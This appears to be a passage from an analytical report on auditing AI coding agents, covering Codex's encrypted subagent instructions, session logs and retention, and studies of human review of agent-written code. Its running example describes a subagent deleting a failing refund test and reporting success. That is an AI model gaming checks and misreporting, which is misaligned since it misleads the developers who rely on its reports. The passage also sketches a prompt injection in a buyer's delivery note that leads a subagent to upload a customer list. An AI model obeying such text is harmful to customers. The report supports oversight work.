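In the shop's case, the developer might see that the main agent created a subagent at 14:02, and that the subagent ran the refund tests, deleted the one for late parcels and reported success. The missing instruction could have been any of these:

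- "Make all the refund tests pass."
- "Delete the late-parcel test."
- "Change the tests to use the new field names."

The first instruction is careless, because deleting a failing test is one way to get the rest to pass. With the second, the subagent did as it was told and the main agent made the mistake. With the third, the subagent went beyond its task. The developer might fix the first two by changing the instructions to the main agent, but that may not help with the third.

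The gap also makes attacks harder to trace. If a buyer's delivery note contains a malicious instruction, the log may show the main agent reading the note and a subagent later uploading the customer list. The developer would suspect a connection but couldn't read the task the main agent gave the subagent. A security team also couldn't check whether that task included a password.

The colleague who reviews the pull request can still see that the test was deleted and ask for it back. Encrypted instructions do more harm when a developer is trying to keep the mistake from happening again.

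The Decoder also reported that several developers had seen delegation fail because the subagent's side couldn't decrypt the instruction, sometimes even when both agents used the same model.

### The request for a readable copy

On 13 June Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment company Zolvat, asked OpenAI to restore the record. Posting on GitHub as ignatremizov, he described the change in *Regression* as the loss of a "readable task audit trail". Under his request, issue 28058 in Codex's public list, OpenAI could keep encrypting the instructions it delivers to subagents, but Codex would also save a readable copy on the user's machine.

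Remizov built a working version with three settings in a fork, a separately maintained copy of the program. The first setting keeps only the ciphertext, as Codex does now. The second delivers ciphertext to the subagent but also saves a readable copy of up to 8 KiB, roughly 8,000 characters of English. The third uses plain text throughout.

According to Vaughan, the issue was still open on 27 July without an official response from OpenAI. But Vaughan also relays an InfoWorld report that an OpenAI contributor had declined the change because "the protocol remains under development". That is a reason to delay a new feature, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI encrypted the instructions.

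The proposal has a weakness as an audit record, because customers can't confirm that the readable copy matches the message the main agent sent. In the fork, the agent supplies the copy in a separate field next to the message that OpenAI encrypts, and only OpenAI can decrypt that message to compare the two. This probably doesn't matter much for debugging, since a model is unlikely to write two different versions, but an investigator who suspects that the agent misbehaved would want better proof that they match.

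In the meantime Vaughan suggests several ways around the encryption:

- Use Luna, which is less capable but keeps readable instructions in Codex.
- Tell the main agent to write each task into a file before it delegates. Vaughan warns that the model may not always comply.
- Run separate Codex sessions and pass the text from one to the next, so that every instruction starts out as a file on the customer's disk.

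Separate sessions give the best record, but the customer has to decide how to divide up the work, which subagents were supposed to do. Vaughan also suggests reading the task in the approval prompt before the subagent starts. This seems unlikely to work if OpenAI's servers encrypt the text before the laptop receives it, because the task in the prompt would be unreadable.

### Possible reasons for the encryption

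Developers' main theory is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the output of a stronger one. An agent that splits a large job into tasks and explains each one produces useful training material. The Decoder noted that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had recently been suspected of being trained this way on the output of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

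If OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, that would explain why Codex encrypted the larger models' instructions and left the smallest model's readable. It would also explain a refusal to save a readable copy, since a competitor could train on it. Vaughan argues that such a copy would preserve whatever protection OpenAI wants, but it wouldn't preserve protection against distillation.

The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible explanation. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate results and has the customer's program store them, so that OpenAI doesn't have to keep them in plain text on its own servers. OpenAI may be handling subagent instructions the same way. But this only explains why the laptop stores the message. The instruction comes from the developer's own request and the shop's own code, so it is hard to see whose privacy OpenAI would protect by hiding it from the developer.

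Vaughan offers another possibility, that OpenAI wanted to stop attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions. Encrypting the laptop's copy would do little against that attack, because the subagent's model receives the instructions in plain text and could still repeat them.

Distillation therefore best fits the known facts, but the evidence is circumstantial and OpenAI may have had more than one reason. The Decoder was still waiting for OpenAI to confirm a reason.

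### What has changed since August

By November 2026 OpenAI had added the practice to its documentation for other companies that build agents. Its API offers subagents, still in beta, on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models, including Luna. An example in the documentation shows a `spawn_agent` call whose message begins with `enc_`. The customer can see which agent sent a message and which one received it, but not the message itself.

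The encryption also covers messages from a subagent back to the main agent, so the one in the same example is unreadable too. Customers still get the ordinary text that subagents produce as they work, and OpenAI's sample programs print it with the subagent's name in front.

The documentation lists no setting for saving a readable copy of the instructions, but the format may change during the beta, so OpenAI could still add one. The documentation covers the API, so it doesn't show what each newer model does in the Codex program that developers run on their laptops.

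Subagents are off by default in the API, so a company that builds on it can avoid the problem by not turning them on. Jobs that several agents could do at once will then take longer. The company can also turn subagents on but tell the main agent not to create any unless the user asks, which OpenAI gives as a sample instruction.

### The dispute over file names in Claude Code

Anthropic also had a dispute with developers in February 2026, over a much smaller change. Claude Code used to list the name of each file it read. An update replaced the list with a count such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the names.

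Developers complained because they used the file names to supervise the agent. If Claude opened an old copy of the refund code, the shop's developer could notice the name and stop Claude before it spent ten minutes editing the wrong file. A count of three files doesn't show whether the agent opened the right ones. Some developers also wanted to see the names for security, so they would know if the agent opened a file containing passwords.

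Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, defended the update as a way to reduce clutter. As agents do more, they produce more output, and Cherny wanted users to focus on the diffs and command results. Anthropic's staff had used the shorter display before the release and liked it.

In response to the complaints, Anthropic changed verbose mode, a setting for users who want more detail, but kept the count as the default. Verbose mode had shown so much, including the model's thinking and subagents' output, that it was a poor substitute for a list of file names. Anthropic cut it back so that it mainly restored the file paths.

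Both sides had a point. A user who watches one agent closely will want the names, while someone running six may get more from a short display. Letting users choose is reasonable, and the argument was mostly about which option Anthropic should make the default.

### Hidden by default and withheld

In the Claude Code case, the developer could always see the names by pressing a key or opening the transcript on the disk. A developer who disliked Anthropic's display could also write a small program to print the names from that file. Codex's instructions were encrypted, and no program on the developer's laptop could read them because only OpenAI had the decryption key.

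We can say the vendor has hidden information by default if the customer can get it without the vendor's cooperation, and has withheld it otherwise.

Hiding information by default can make an agent harder to supervise, even if the vendor keeps complete logs. Most people rarely change a setting or open a log file, so what they notice during a run depends on what the screen shows. A file name that the developer finds in the log the next day is useful for an investigation, but by then it is too late to stop the agent.

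The vendor might release some information on request, which places it between the two categories. Vaughan notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its Compliance Platform, a service for business customers, keeps readable copies of the encrypted instructions. If it does, a large company could perhaps recover the instructions its agents sent each other, but a developer with an ordinary account could not.

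### The harness and the keys

Both disputes were about tools that run on the customer's own machine. Even then, the vendor writes the harness, so it decides what appears on the screen and what goes into the log. Anthropic used this control when it shortened the display. The vendor also runs the model on its own servers, so it can encrypt text before the customer's machine receives it, as OpenAI did with the instructions.

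A customer can deal with the first kind of control fairly easily. Codex is open source, so a developer who dislikes its display can change it. Remizov's fork changes what Codex saves, but it can't decrypt OpenAI's messages and gets a readable copy only by having the model write one. A customer can escape the second kind of control only by using another model or avoiding the feature.

Running the code on the vendor's servers doesn't necessarily reduce what the customer can see. A customer of OpenAI's hosted service can follow the agent's output as it works, and the 2025 version of Codex cloud linked the agent's claims to the terminal commands behind them. A developer there could know more about a particular test run than one whose laptop holds an encrypted instruction. On a laptop, though, the developer can also use tools independent of the AI vendor to record which files change and which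 programs start. In the vendor's sandbox, the customer loses that fallback and mostly has to rely on the vendor's own record.

OpenAI keeps detailed logs of its own use of Codex so that its staff can "understand and audit what the agent did", according to *Running Codex safely*. The shop's developer wants the same kind of logs for the same reason.

### What remains of a hosted session

When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the session log may be the only detailed record of what it did. How long the log is kept and who can delete it therefore matter more than when the agent runs on a laptop.

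OpenAI stores an *Agents API* session so that the customer can return to it later and give the agent more work. The customer can delete the session and any artifacts, which are the files the agent has published as results. OpenAI may keep the separate misuse logs for longer than the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

Neither company's managed agent service is compatible with zero data retention in its standard form:

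| Service | What the vendor stores | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API, with a harness the customer runs | Responses for at least 30 days by default; misuse logs for up to 30 days | Available to customers that OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI's Agents API | The session until the customer deletes it; misuse logs for up to 30 days | Not available |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | The session transcript until the customer deletes it | Incompatible with the stored transcript |

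A customer's own program can call OpenAI's models through the Responses API. A bank that must leave no copy with OpenAI could build its agent on this API and run the harness itself. It would then have to store the conversation on its own systems and handle crashes, which is much of the work a managed service takes over. Anthropic's private beta for larger organisations is a partial compromise, since it lets them keep the session history themselves.

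OpenAI lets customers of some of its services choose the region where their data is stored, but the Agents API supports only the United States. A European company that has promised to keep its customers' data in Europe may have to rule out the API for that reason alone.

A customer who wants an independent copy of a hosted session should arrange to save one before the run starts. OpenAI's service streams an agent's output to the customer's application, which can save it as it arrives. Anthropic's customers can read the events in a session and store them elsewhere. Either copy will have the same gaps as the original. If the instructions to subagents arrive encrypted, for example, the customer saves them in encrypted form and may be unable to read them after closing its account.

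The log may also outlast the files it refers to. OpenAI deletes the contents of a hosted container in its Responses API once the container expires. Suppose the agent that counted the shop's 212 overpaid buyers first saved a list of their orders in a temporary file there. After the container expired, the log might still show the command that created the list, but the list would be gone. To check the count, the owner would have to run the command again on data that may have changed since.

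Being able to delete sessions protects privacy but makes the record less reliable as evidence. If the shop's developer can delete sessions, they can also erase the run in which an agent removed the late-parcel test. A shop that wants to rely on its logs should save a copy where the people who run the agents can't change it. Auditors may ask for stronger proof that nobody has altered the record.

Deleting a log from the customer's own machine can be harder than it looks. *Codex CLI に貼った API キーは ~/.codex/sessions と SQLite に平文で残る*, by supportapp3, describes a test in which a dummy password for an online service was pasted into a prompt in Codex version 0.172.0. Codex stored the password in plain text in both the session files and a local database. Its delete command left the password in the database file, though a run with the `--ephemeral` option left no trace of it. A thief might therefore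 be able to read a password on the developer's laptop that the developer thought was gone. The developer still can't read what one agent told another to do on that laptop.

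## Whether people review AI-written code and what they find

A colleague who reviews a change can read the diff even if the session log has gaps. Whether the review makes the change any safer depends on how closely the colleague reads and what problems a careful reader can find.

Before coding agents existed, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied teams at Microsoft through observation, interviews, surveys and hundreds of review comments. Developers and managers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept team members aware of each other's work and led to alternative solutions.

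At the web shop, a colleague who reviews the refund diff might find nothing wrong but still learn how refunds now work, which will help when a buyer complains. If nobody reads the agent's changes, the shop misses out on that knowledge as well as the chance to catch a bug.

### How often people take part

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to examine 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Only AI agents reviewed another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

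These figures don't show how often people review each other's code in the same projects, so they aren't enough to conclude that people mostly ignore what agents write. Duma and colleagues compared the two in repositories for which they had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Recorded review | 9,616 agent-written pull requests | 5,574 human-written pull requests |
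|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| By both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human part | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these repositories, people took part in about 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. The overall figure for agent-written pull requests is only 15.9% because participation was much lower in the other repositories. By subtraction, people took part in 10.2% of the 23,980 agent-written pull requests there. Some of these projects may have a single developer with no colleague to ask for a review, so their human-written changes might go unreviewed too. The 15.9% fairly describes the whole collection, but it doesn't show that people avoid reviewing a change because an agent wrote it.

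People's behavior in the reviews differed more. They were much less likely to review without an AI reviewer when an agent had written the pull request. About 26% of their comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

A command can follow careful reading. The shop's colleague might notice the late-parcel problem and tell the agent to fix it, where they would have explained the problem to a human author. But telling an agent to run the tests again requires no reading. Excluding commands to agents and other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request, roughly 40% fewer than the 0.74 per human-written one. The study didn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes, so some of the gap may be because the agents had easier jobs.

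The figures also don't separate the developer who gave the agent the task from other people. If the shop's developer writes "now update the tests" under the agent's pull request, that counts as human participation, even if nobody else has looked at the code.

### Silent approvals

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, and they warn that maintainers may inspect code without leaving a trace. If the colleague spent 20 minutes on the refund diff, tried a late parcel and merged the change without commenting, the study would count it as unreviewed. A "thanks" written without opening the diff would count as human participation. Reviewsaur looked for written comments on approvals and found that silent approval is common, so the study could have missed many reviews.

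Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, checked whether someone other than the pull request's author had submitted a formal GitHub review, which can approve a change, comment on it or ask for revisions. This measure includes approvals without comments. Their data covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, up to June 2026, from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects.

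About 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use had a formal human review, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a few very active contributors account for it.

The 80% and 30% figures are compatible. Bodkin and colleagues counted only merged changes, from organisations that often have staff to review them. Their AI category also includes code that a person wrote with an AI tool's help and submitted under their own name. A study that looks for comments in a wide range of projects will find far less review.

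Review was rarer for accounts that submit changes in bulk. The researchers identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, whether or not they showed signs of AI use. About half of such accounts' pull requests had a human review in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30%. It fell less, to about 40%, in a fixed set of active repositories, so part of the drop comes from changes in which projects the data cover.

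Even when people review a change, they may be giving each line less attention. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate per line would fall to 35% of its earlier level. The rate could therefore have fallen this far without reviewers putting in less effort, since they may have had nearly three times as much code to read in the same number of hours. Long stretches of repetitive code also need fewer comments per line, so useful attention may have fallen less than these figures suggest.

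Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He was also describing a wider loss of human ownership of research. This is one person's account and doesn't show how much of its code OpenAI reviews.

### What happens as reviewers get used to agents

A person who has approved 50 good changes from an agent may read the next one less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in AIDev. It compared early and later reviews, over about seven months, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests.

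| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell between January and June 2025, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Agents' pull requests also stayed about the same length.

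Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would approve more of its changes but inspect them just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less.

I don't think the comments can settle this, because even a reviewer who read every line would have approved more and commented less if the agents' code improved during 2025 or developers learned to give agents better instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time.

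They suggest that when one reviewer has approved many changes in a row, teams have a second reviewer inspect those changes again. This would be a good test of the two explanations. If the second reviewer finds few faults, the first was probably right to approve the changes.

The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading, since it includes time when the pull request sits unopened, such as overnight. The researchers think reviewers had longer queues.

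### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
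| Tests of the risky behaviour are what usually persuades them to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is what usually persuades them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They would block a change if they couldn't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason to stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code, but less likely to treat them as sufficient. This makes sense if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, since it may have overlooked the same case in both.

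Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, about 40% mentioned missing knowledge of the project. A similar difficulty arises when nobody can explain the change, since even the person who prompted the agent may not be able to. Half the respondents said they would ask for clarification about complicated logic in an AI-written change, compared with 71% for a human-written one.

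*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports how the same 239 people answered questions about workload. Nearly 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. About two-thirds wanted automated checks to pass before they started reading an AI-written change, and a similar share would put off or skip one with a vague description.

They were also less willing to accept an AI-written change without further explanation, even if it had passed the automated checks. The gap was biggest for changes that supposedly tidy up code without altering what it does, which 52.3% were likely to accept from a human and 19.7% from an AI. The agent that deleted the shop's late-parcel test was doing this sort of job. For security-sensitive code, few people would accept a change from either a human or an AI without an explanation.

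The question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human, so the researchers treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

Some respondents said they had stopped teaching. Of the 195 who gave a substantive description of how their communication had changed, 28% said it had become more direct or less like mentoring when they reviewed AI-written code. Learning, one of the benefits of code review that Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft, may therefore shrink even if reviewers catch just as many bugs. The reviewer can still learn from the agent's code, but no junior developer learns from the reviewer's comments unless the person who set the task reads them.

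Surveys like this are better evidence of what people think they should do than of what they do in practice. The reviewers in AIDev asked agents for changes less often as they gained experience. Both findings can be true, because someone may distrust AI-written code in general but have learned to trust the agent they use every day. Survey respondents may also overstate how carefully they review code.

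### Whether people catch the faults

The best way to find out whether reviewers catch faults is to plant some and count how many people notice. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 385 participants. Each reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a suggested edit, which could be right or wrong. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the edit to a person or an AI.

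People accepted wrong edits more often when the code was complicated, but labelling an edit as AI-written had no statistically supported effect. Requiring a label on every AI-written change may therefore do little to improve people's judgement, whereas keeping changes simple could help. However, participants judged an edit suggested during a review, which is a smaller task than judging a whole pull request from an agent.

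In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Other participants saw each of those parts without the label, so the researchers could compare how much attention the same lines received with and without it.

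Participants looked at code for longer when it had the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eye movements were much the same with and without the label, which the researchers took to mean that they read no more thoroughly. Fourteen of the 32 used the prompt shown with the label, either to check the code against it or to understand the code's purpose. This gives the shop's reviewer another reason to ask for the original task along with the diff.

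The researchers had planted faults in the files, but only to make the reviews realistic. They told participants they wouldn't be assessed, and didn't measure how many faults the participants found. The extra time may have helped people find more faults, or they may have spent it worrying about code that was fine.

Tang and colleagues did find a benefit from disclosure in an earlier experiment, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. The 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and performed better, when they knew a language model had written the code. But they were repairing the code themselves, and people have more reason to understand code they have to repair than someone else's change they only have to approve or reject.

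All three experiments test how people act when they know or believe that an AI wrote the code. They can't show whether people miss more faults in real AI-written code than in human-written code. The code itself could have a different effect from the label, because an AI's mistakes may be harder to see. In the survey, 29% of those who found AI-written changes harder to approve said the code could look convincing and still be wrong.

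An experiment on this would pair real agent-written changes that have known faults with human-written changes that have similar faults, and remove any sign of who wrote them. It should include faults like the late-parcel refund, which reviewers can find only if they know the business. Giving half the reviewers a written description of the shop's rules would show how much of the difficulty comes from the code and how much from missing knowledge.

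### How much of the code maintainers would accept

Reviewers still have good reason to read what agents write. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) compared several models on it in November, and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%.

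Even the best model on this benchmark often produces changes that a maintainer would reject. A maintainer can reject a change that works, for example because it duplicates existing code or will be hard to maintain, so the score doesn't mean that half the changes contain bugs. Benchmark tasks also aren't a random sample of everyday work, so the web shop's agent may do much better on two-line fixes.

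Real projects accepted a larger share of pull requests from most agents in AIDev, even though those agents used older models. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found merge rates from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. A high merge rate doesn't mean an agent would do well on a fixed set of hard tasks, because developers choose which jobs to give an agent and can throw away a poor attempt before opening a pull request. Some maintainers may also have merged changes that stricter maintainers would have refused.

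*Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises a study in which Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on particular lines of agent-written pull requests. Reviewers often raised documentation, code structure, style, testing and security, as well as whether the code worked. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. That could mean the code needed more correction, or that repeating a request to an agent is easier than repeating it to a colleague.

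Agents do better than people on some measures. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a comparison group of people. The agents' code was less likely than people's to contain warning signs of a security problem, mainly because it had fewer passwords written into it and made less use of risky commands that run text as code. Projects later reversed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for people's, but that figure leaves out problems nobody noticed.

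### Whether hosting reduces review

Hosting could reduce review in several ways. A developer who doesn't see the agent's commands as they run may know less about the change when reviewing it. Starting five hosted tasks at once takes much less effort than reading the five diffs they produce. If the vendor's page shows a short summary and a green tick beside the button that creates the pull request, the developer may press it without scrolling down to the diff.

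But hosting can also encourage review. A hosted agent normally returns its work as a branch or a pull request, which a colleague can review. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop can push the result straight to the main branch if the team's settings allow it. Studies of pull requests don't include those changes, so they may overstate how often code from local agents is reviewed.

The merge data allow only a rough comparison. The pull requests date from before August 2025, and Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code launched that October. Devin and Copilot's agent ran on their vendors' servers, while Codex and Cursor were available in both hosted and local versions.

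| Agent | Where it ran | Share merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Vendor's servers | 53.8% | 8.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Vendor's servers | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |
| Codex | Either | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Either | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Usually the developer's computer or the project's own automation | 59.0% | Just under 2 hours |

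The two agents that clearly ran on vendors' servers had the longest times and the lowest merge rates. Copilot's pull requests also drew the most human reviews and requests for changes, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal*. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if hosting greatly reduced review.

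Codex complicates this because at least half of its completed pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute, too soon for a colleague to receive a notification and read much code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that Codex's pull requests received the fewest comments. If most of these pull requests came from the cloud version, running agents on the vendor's machines would look much worse. Yu and colleagues describe the Codex in their data as the command-line version, which runs on the developer's machine, but Watanabe and colleagues don't record where it ran.

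A developer who merges a pull request within a minute may still have read the code, because Codex's cloud version lets them read the diff before opening the pull request. GitHub would have no record of that reading. The reviewer would still be the person who set the task, so a colleague who knows about late parcels would have had no chance to object.

Several other differences between the products could explain the figures, and any of them could affect review more than the location of the sandbox does. Codex's changes tended to be smaller and its descriptions better organised, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* suggests that developers may have given it simpler tasks. Some products add an AI reviewer automatically. Large companies with strict approval rules may also prefer one product, while people working alone prefer another.

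The findings conflict even on Devin. Watanabe and colleagues found that it received little attention from reviewers, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports much more discussion of its pull requests than of other agents'. Watanabe and colleagues excluded bot comments, which may explain part of the difference.

These studies also share most of their data, so their agreement on other points is weaker evidence than it seems. All of the data predates the current models and services. A developer in December 2026 can run many more agents at once, and for longer, than one in early 2025 could.

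### A study that could settle it

A company could answer the question by randomly assigning each programming task to a hosted or a local run. Both groups would use the same agent, model and instructions, and every change would need a pull request and a colleague's approval. Otherwise the results would partly reflect how strict each team is about review.

A separate team would add a known fault to some of the changes after the agent had finished but before the developer saw its work. Each developer and reviewer would then see whatever the hosted or local version normally shows them. The team would block the faulty changes from release and reveal the faults after the review.

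The main result would be the share of planted faults that people caught in each group. The company should count the developer's own check separately from the colleague's review, because hosting might weaken only the developer's check. It should also record who opened the diff, how long they had it on screen and whether they ran the code, since someone who leaves no comments may still have looked.

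If people catch 60% of the faults after local runs and 50% after hosted ones, the company would need about 390 faulty changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if a few reviewers handled most of the changes. A large software company or a vendor that offers both versions could do this.

Reviewers who know about the planted faults would probably read more carefully than usual. The company could reduce this effect by getting staff to agree in advance that some changes might contain planted faults, then planting them rarely over a trial of several months. It could also compare how long people spent reading before and during the trial. If reading time jumped in both groups, the trial might still show whether hosting makes a difference, but it would overstate how many faults people normally catch.

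## What it takes to change vendor or keep part of the system

Code review happens in the customer's own repository, so a web shop that drops its AI vendor can keep reviewing changes as before. Moving the agent's session logs, memory and stored passwords may be harder, depending on which parts of the system the shop kept for itself from the start.

### Renting only the model

AI Engineer (2026), the website of a conference for AI developers, describes three levels of service for Anthropic's Claude models. Customers can rent only the model and build the harness and everything around it themselves. They can also use Anthropic's ready-made harness but host it themselves. With Managed Agents, Anthropic runs both the harness and the servers.

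The best argument for renting as little as possible is that a model is fairly easy to replace, but the records that build up around it are not. After a year, the shop's agent may have notes on how refunds work, hundreds of logs containing the reasons for old decisions, and instructions that the developer has corrected many times. If the shop holds these records, it can send its next request to another company's model, but if the vendor holds them all, the shop will hesitate to leave even when prices rise.

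Terms can also change quickly, as they did when Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule. A customer with its own harness could have used a different vendor's model until Anthropic offered an alternative. Such a customer also writes its own log, which the vendor can't edit or delete.

In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, Messer (2026) compares agent services to Oracle's databases. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, works with many companies' products, but Oracle added its own extension, PL/SQL. Customers spent decades writing business rules in PL/SQL, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting them. Messer, an entrepreneur who also promotes a data network called Collective[i] in the article, expects AI companies to keep customers in the same way. His chart shows the share of enterprises using three or more families of AI models rising from 68% to 81%. Many companies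 could therefore already move some work, although the figure doesn't show how many run their own harness.

The comparison only partly fits, because PL/SQL needs a database that supports it, while an agent's instructions are mostly in plain English, which any vendor's model can read. Rewriting code has also become much faster, as Sumner's 11-day translation of Bun showed. An agent could probably rewrite most of the shop's connections to its old vendor, but it couldn't recreate a log that nobody saved. The records are therefore a better reason than the code to keep part of the system.

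### Anthropic's sandboxes and tunnels

In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced two ways to keep more of the work inside a customer's network. One is a self-hosted sandbox, where the agent's commands run on the customer's machine while Anthropic runs the harness. The customer chooses the machine's size, software and network rules, and can monitor the machine with existing security tools.

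The customer also becomes responsible for protecting that machine. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, this includes restricting outgoing traffic and guarding the key to the queue where the customer's worker program gets its tasks. Anthropic doesn't inspect the software in the sandbox, so it can't detect tampering.

The conversation and the tool outputs pass through the customer's worker, so the customer can keep its own record by saving them there as they arrive. It can later compare that record with Anthropic's transcript.

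Anthropic still stores the transcript, the agent's skills (reusable instructions and programs for particular jobs) and its memory stores, where the agent keeps notes between sessions. The sandbox gets a temporary copy of the notes, and the worker sends any changes back. Moving the sandbox to the shop's own server can therefore still leave most of what the agent has learned with Anthropic.

The second feature, the tunnel, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Suppose the shop's order database is on a private network, behind an MCP server that lets an agent look up an order. Normally the shop would have to make that server reachable from the internet. With a tunnel, a small gateway inside the shop's network opens one outgoing connection. The agent's requests arrive through that connection, so the firewall doesn't have to accept incoming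 connections.

The tunnel keeps the database private, but the orders the agent looks up still go to Anthropic, because the model has to read them. Anthropic explains that the tunnel works independently of the sandbox, so the shop could use it even if the agent's code runs on Anthropic's servers.

The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* pointed out that companies couldn't yet run the whole agent on their own premises. In November, Anthropic removed much of that limit with a private beta of the whole service. Customers in the beta can send model requests directly to Anthropic, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or through their own gateway. Anthropic describes these as routes to Claude, so they don't give customers a choice of model. Developers use the same core interface as in the hosted service, which should make moving between the two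 easier.

Even the model can now run on the customer's site. On 2 December, Amazon announced that it will install and operate equipment for Claude in customers' own data centres (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). The customer supplies the space and power. Amazon says that all prompts and answers are processed on site and that Anthropic has no access to them. A bank that chose this would rely less on Anthropic but would need Amazon to keep the machines running.

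### OpenAI's choice of environments

OpenAI's *Architecture* lists three settings for an agent in the Agents API:

- `none`: the agent has no computer of its own but can call outside tools. It could answer questions from the shop's helpdesk but couldn't test the refund code in a sandbox.
- `openai_hosted`: OpenAI creates and manages a sandbox.
- `self_hosted`: the customer supplies the computer, which can be a rented sandbox or even a laptop. A program called an executor runs the commands that the harness requests.

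With the last setting, the shop has to start the computer, reconnect it if the connection drops, and save any files the shop needs. Before switching the computer off, the shop also has to check that no command is still waiting to run.

Companies that rent out sandboxes can take over some of this. E2B's *OpenAI Agents API* describes two arrangements. In the first, the shop's application starts and stops the sandbox using E2B's development kit. In the second, a separate controller starts and stops it when OpenAI sends a notification, and the application contains no E2B code. That should make it easier to change sandbox provider later.

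OpenAI runs the harness and keeps the session under all three settings. But it built the service on the open-source Codex harness, so customers can study how the harness handles model calls and tools. They can also run Codex themselves without the Agents API, with any compatible model, including another company's. They would then need their own way to store sessions, recover from crashes and keep long jobs running, and they still couldn't read the encrypted parts of old sessions.

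### Agents in Amazon's cloud

A company that already uses Amazon's cloud, AWS, can run OpenAI's agents there. Amazon offered the service as a limited preview in April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) described it as a public preview on 1 December.

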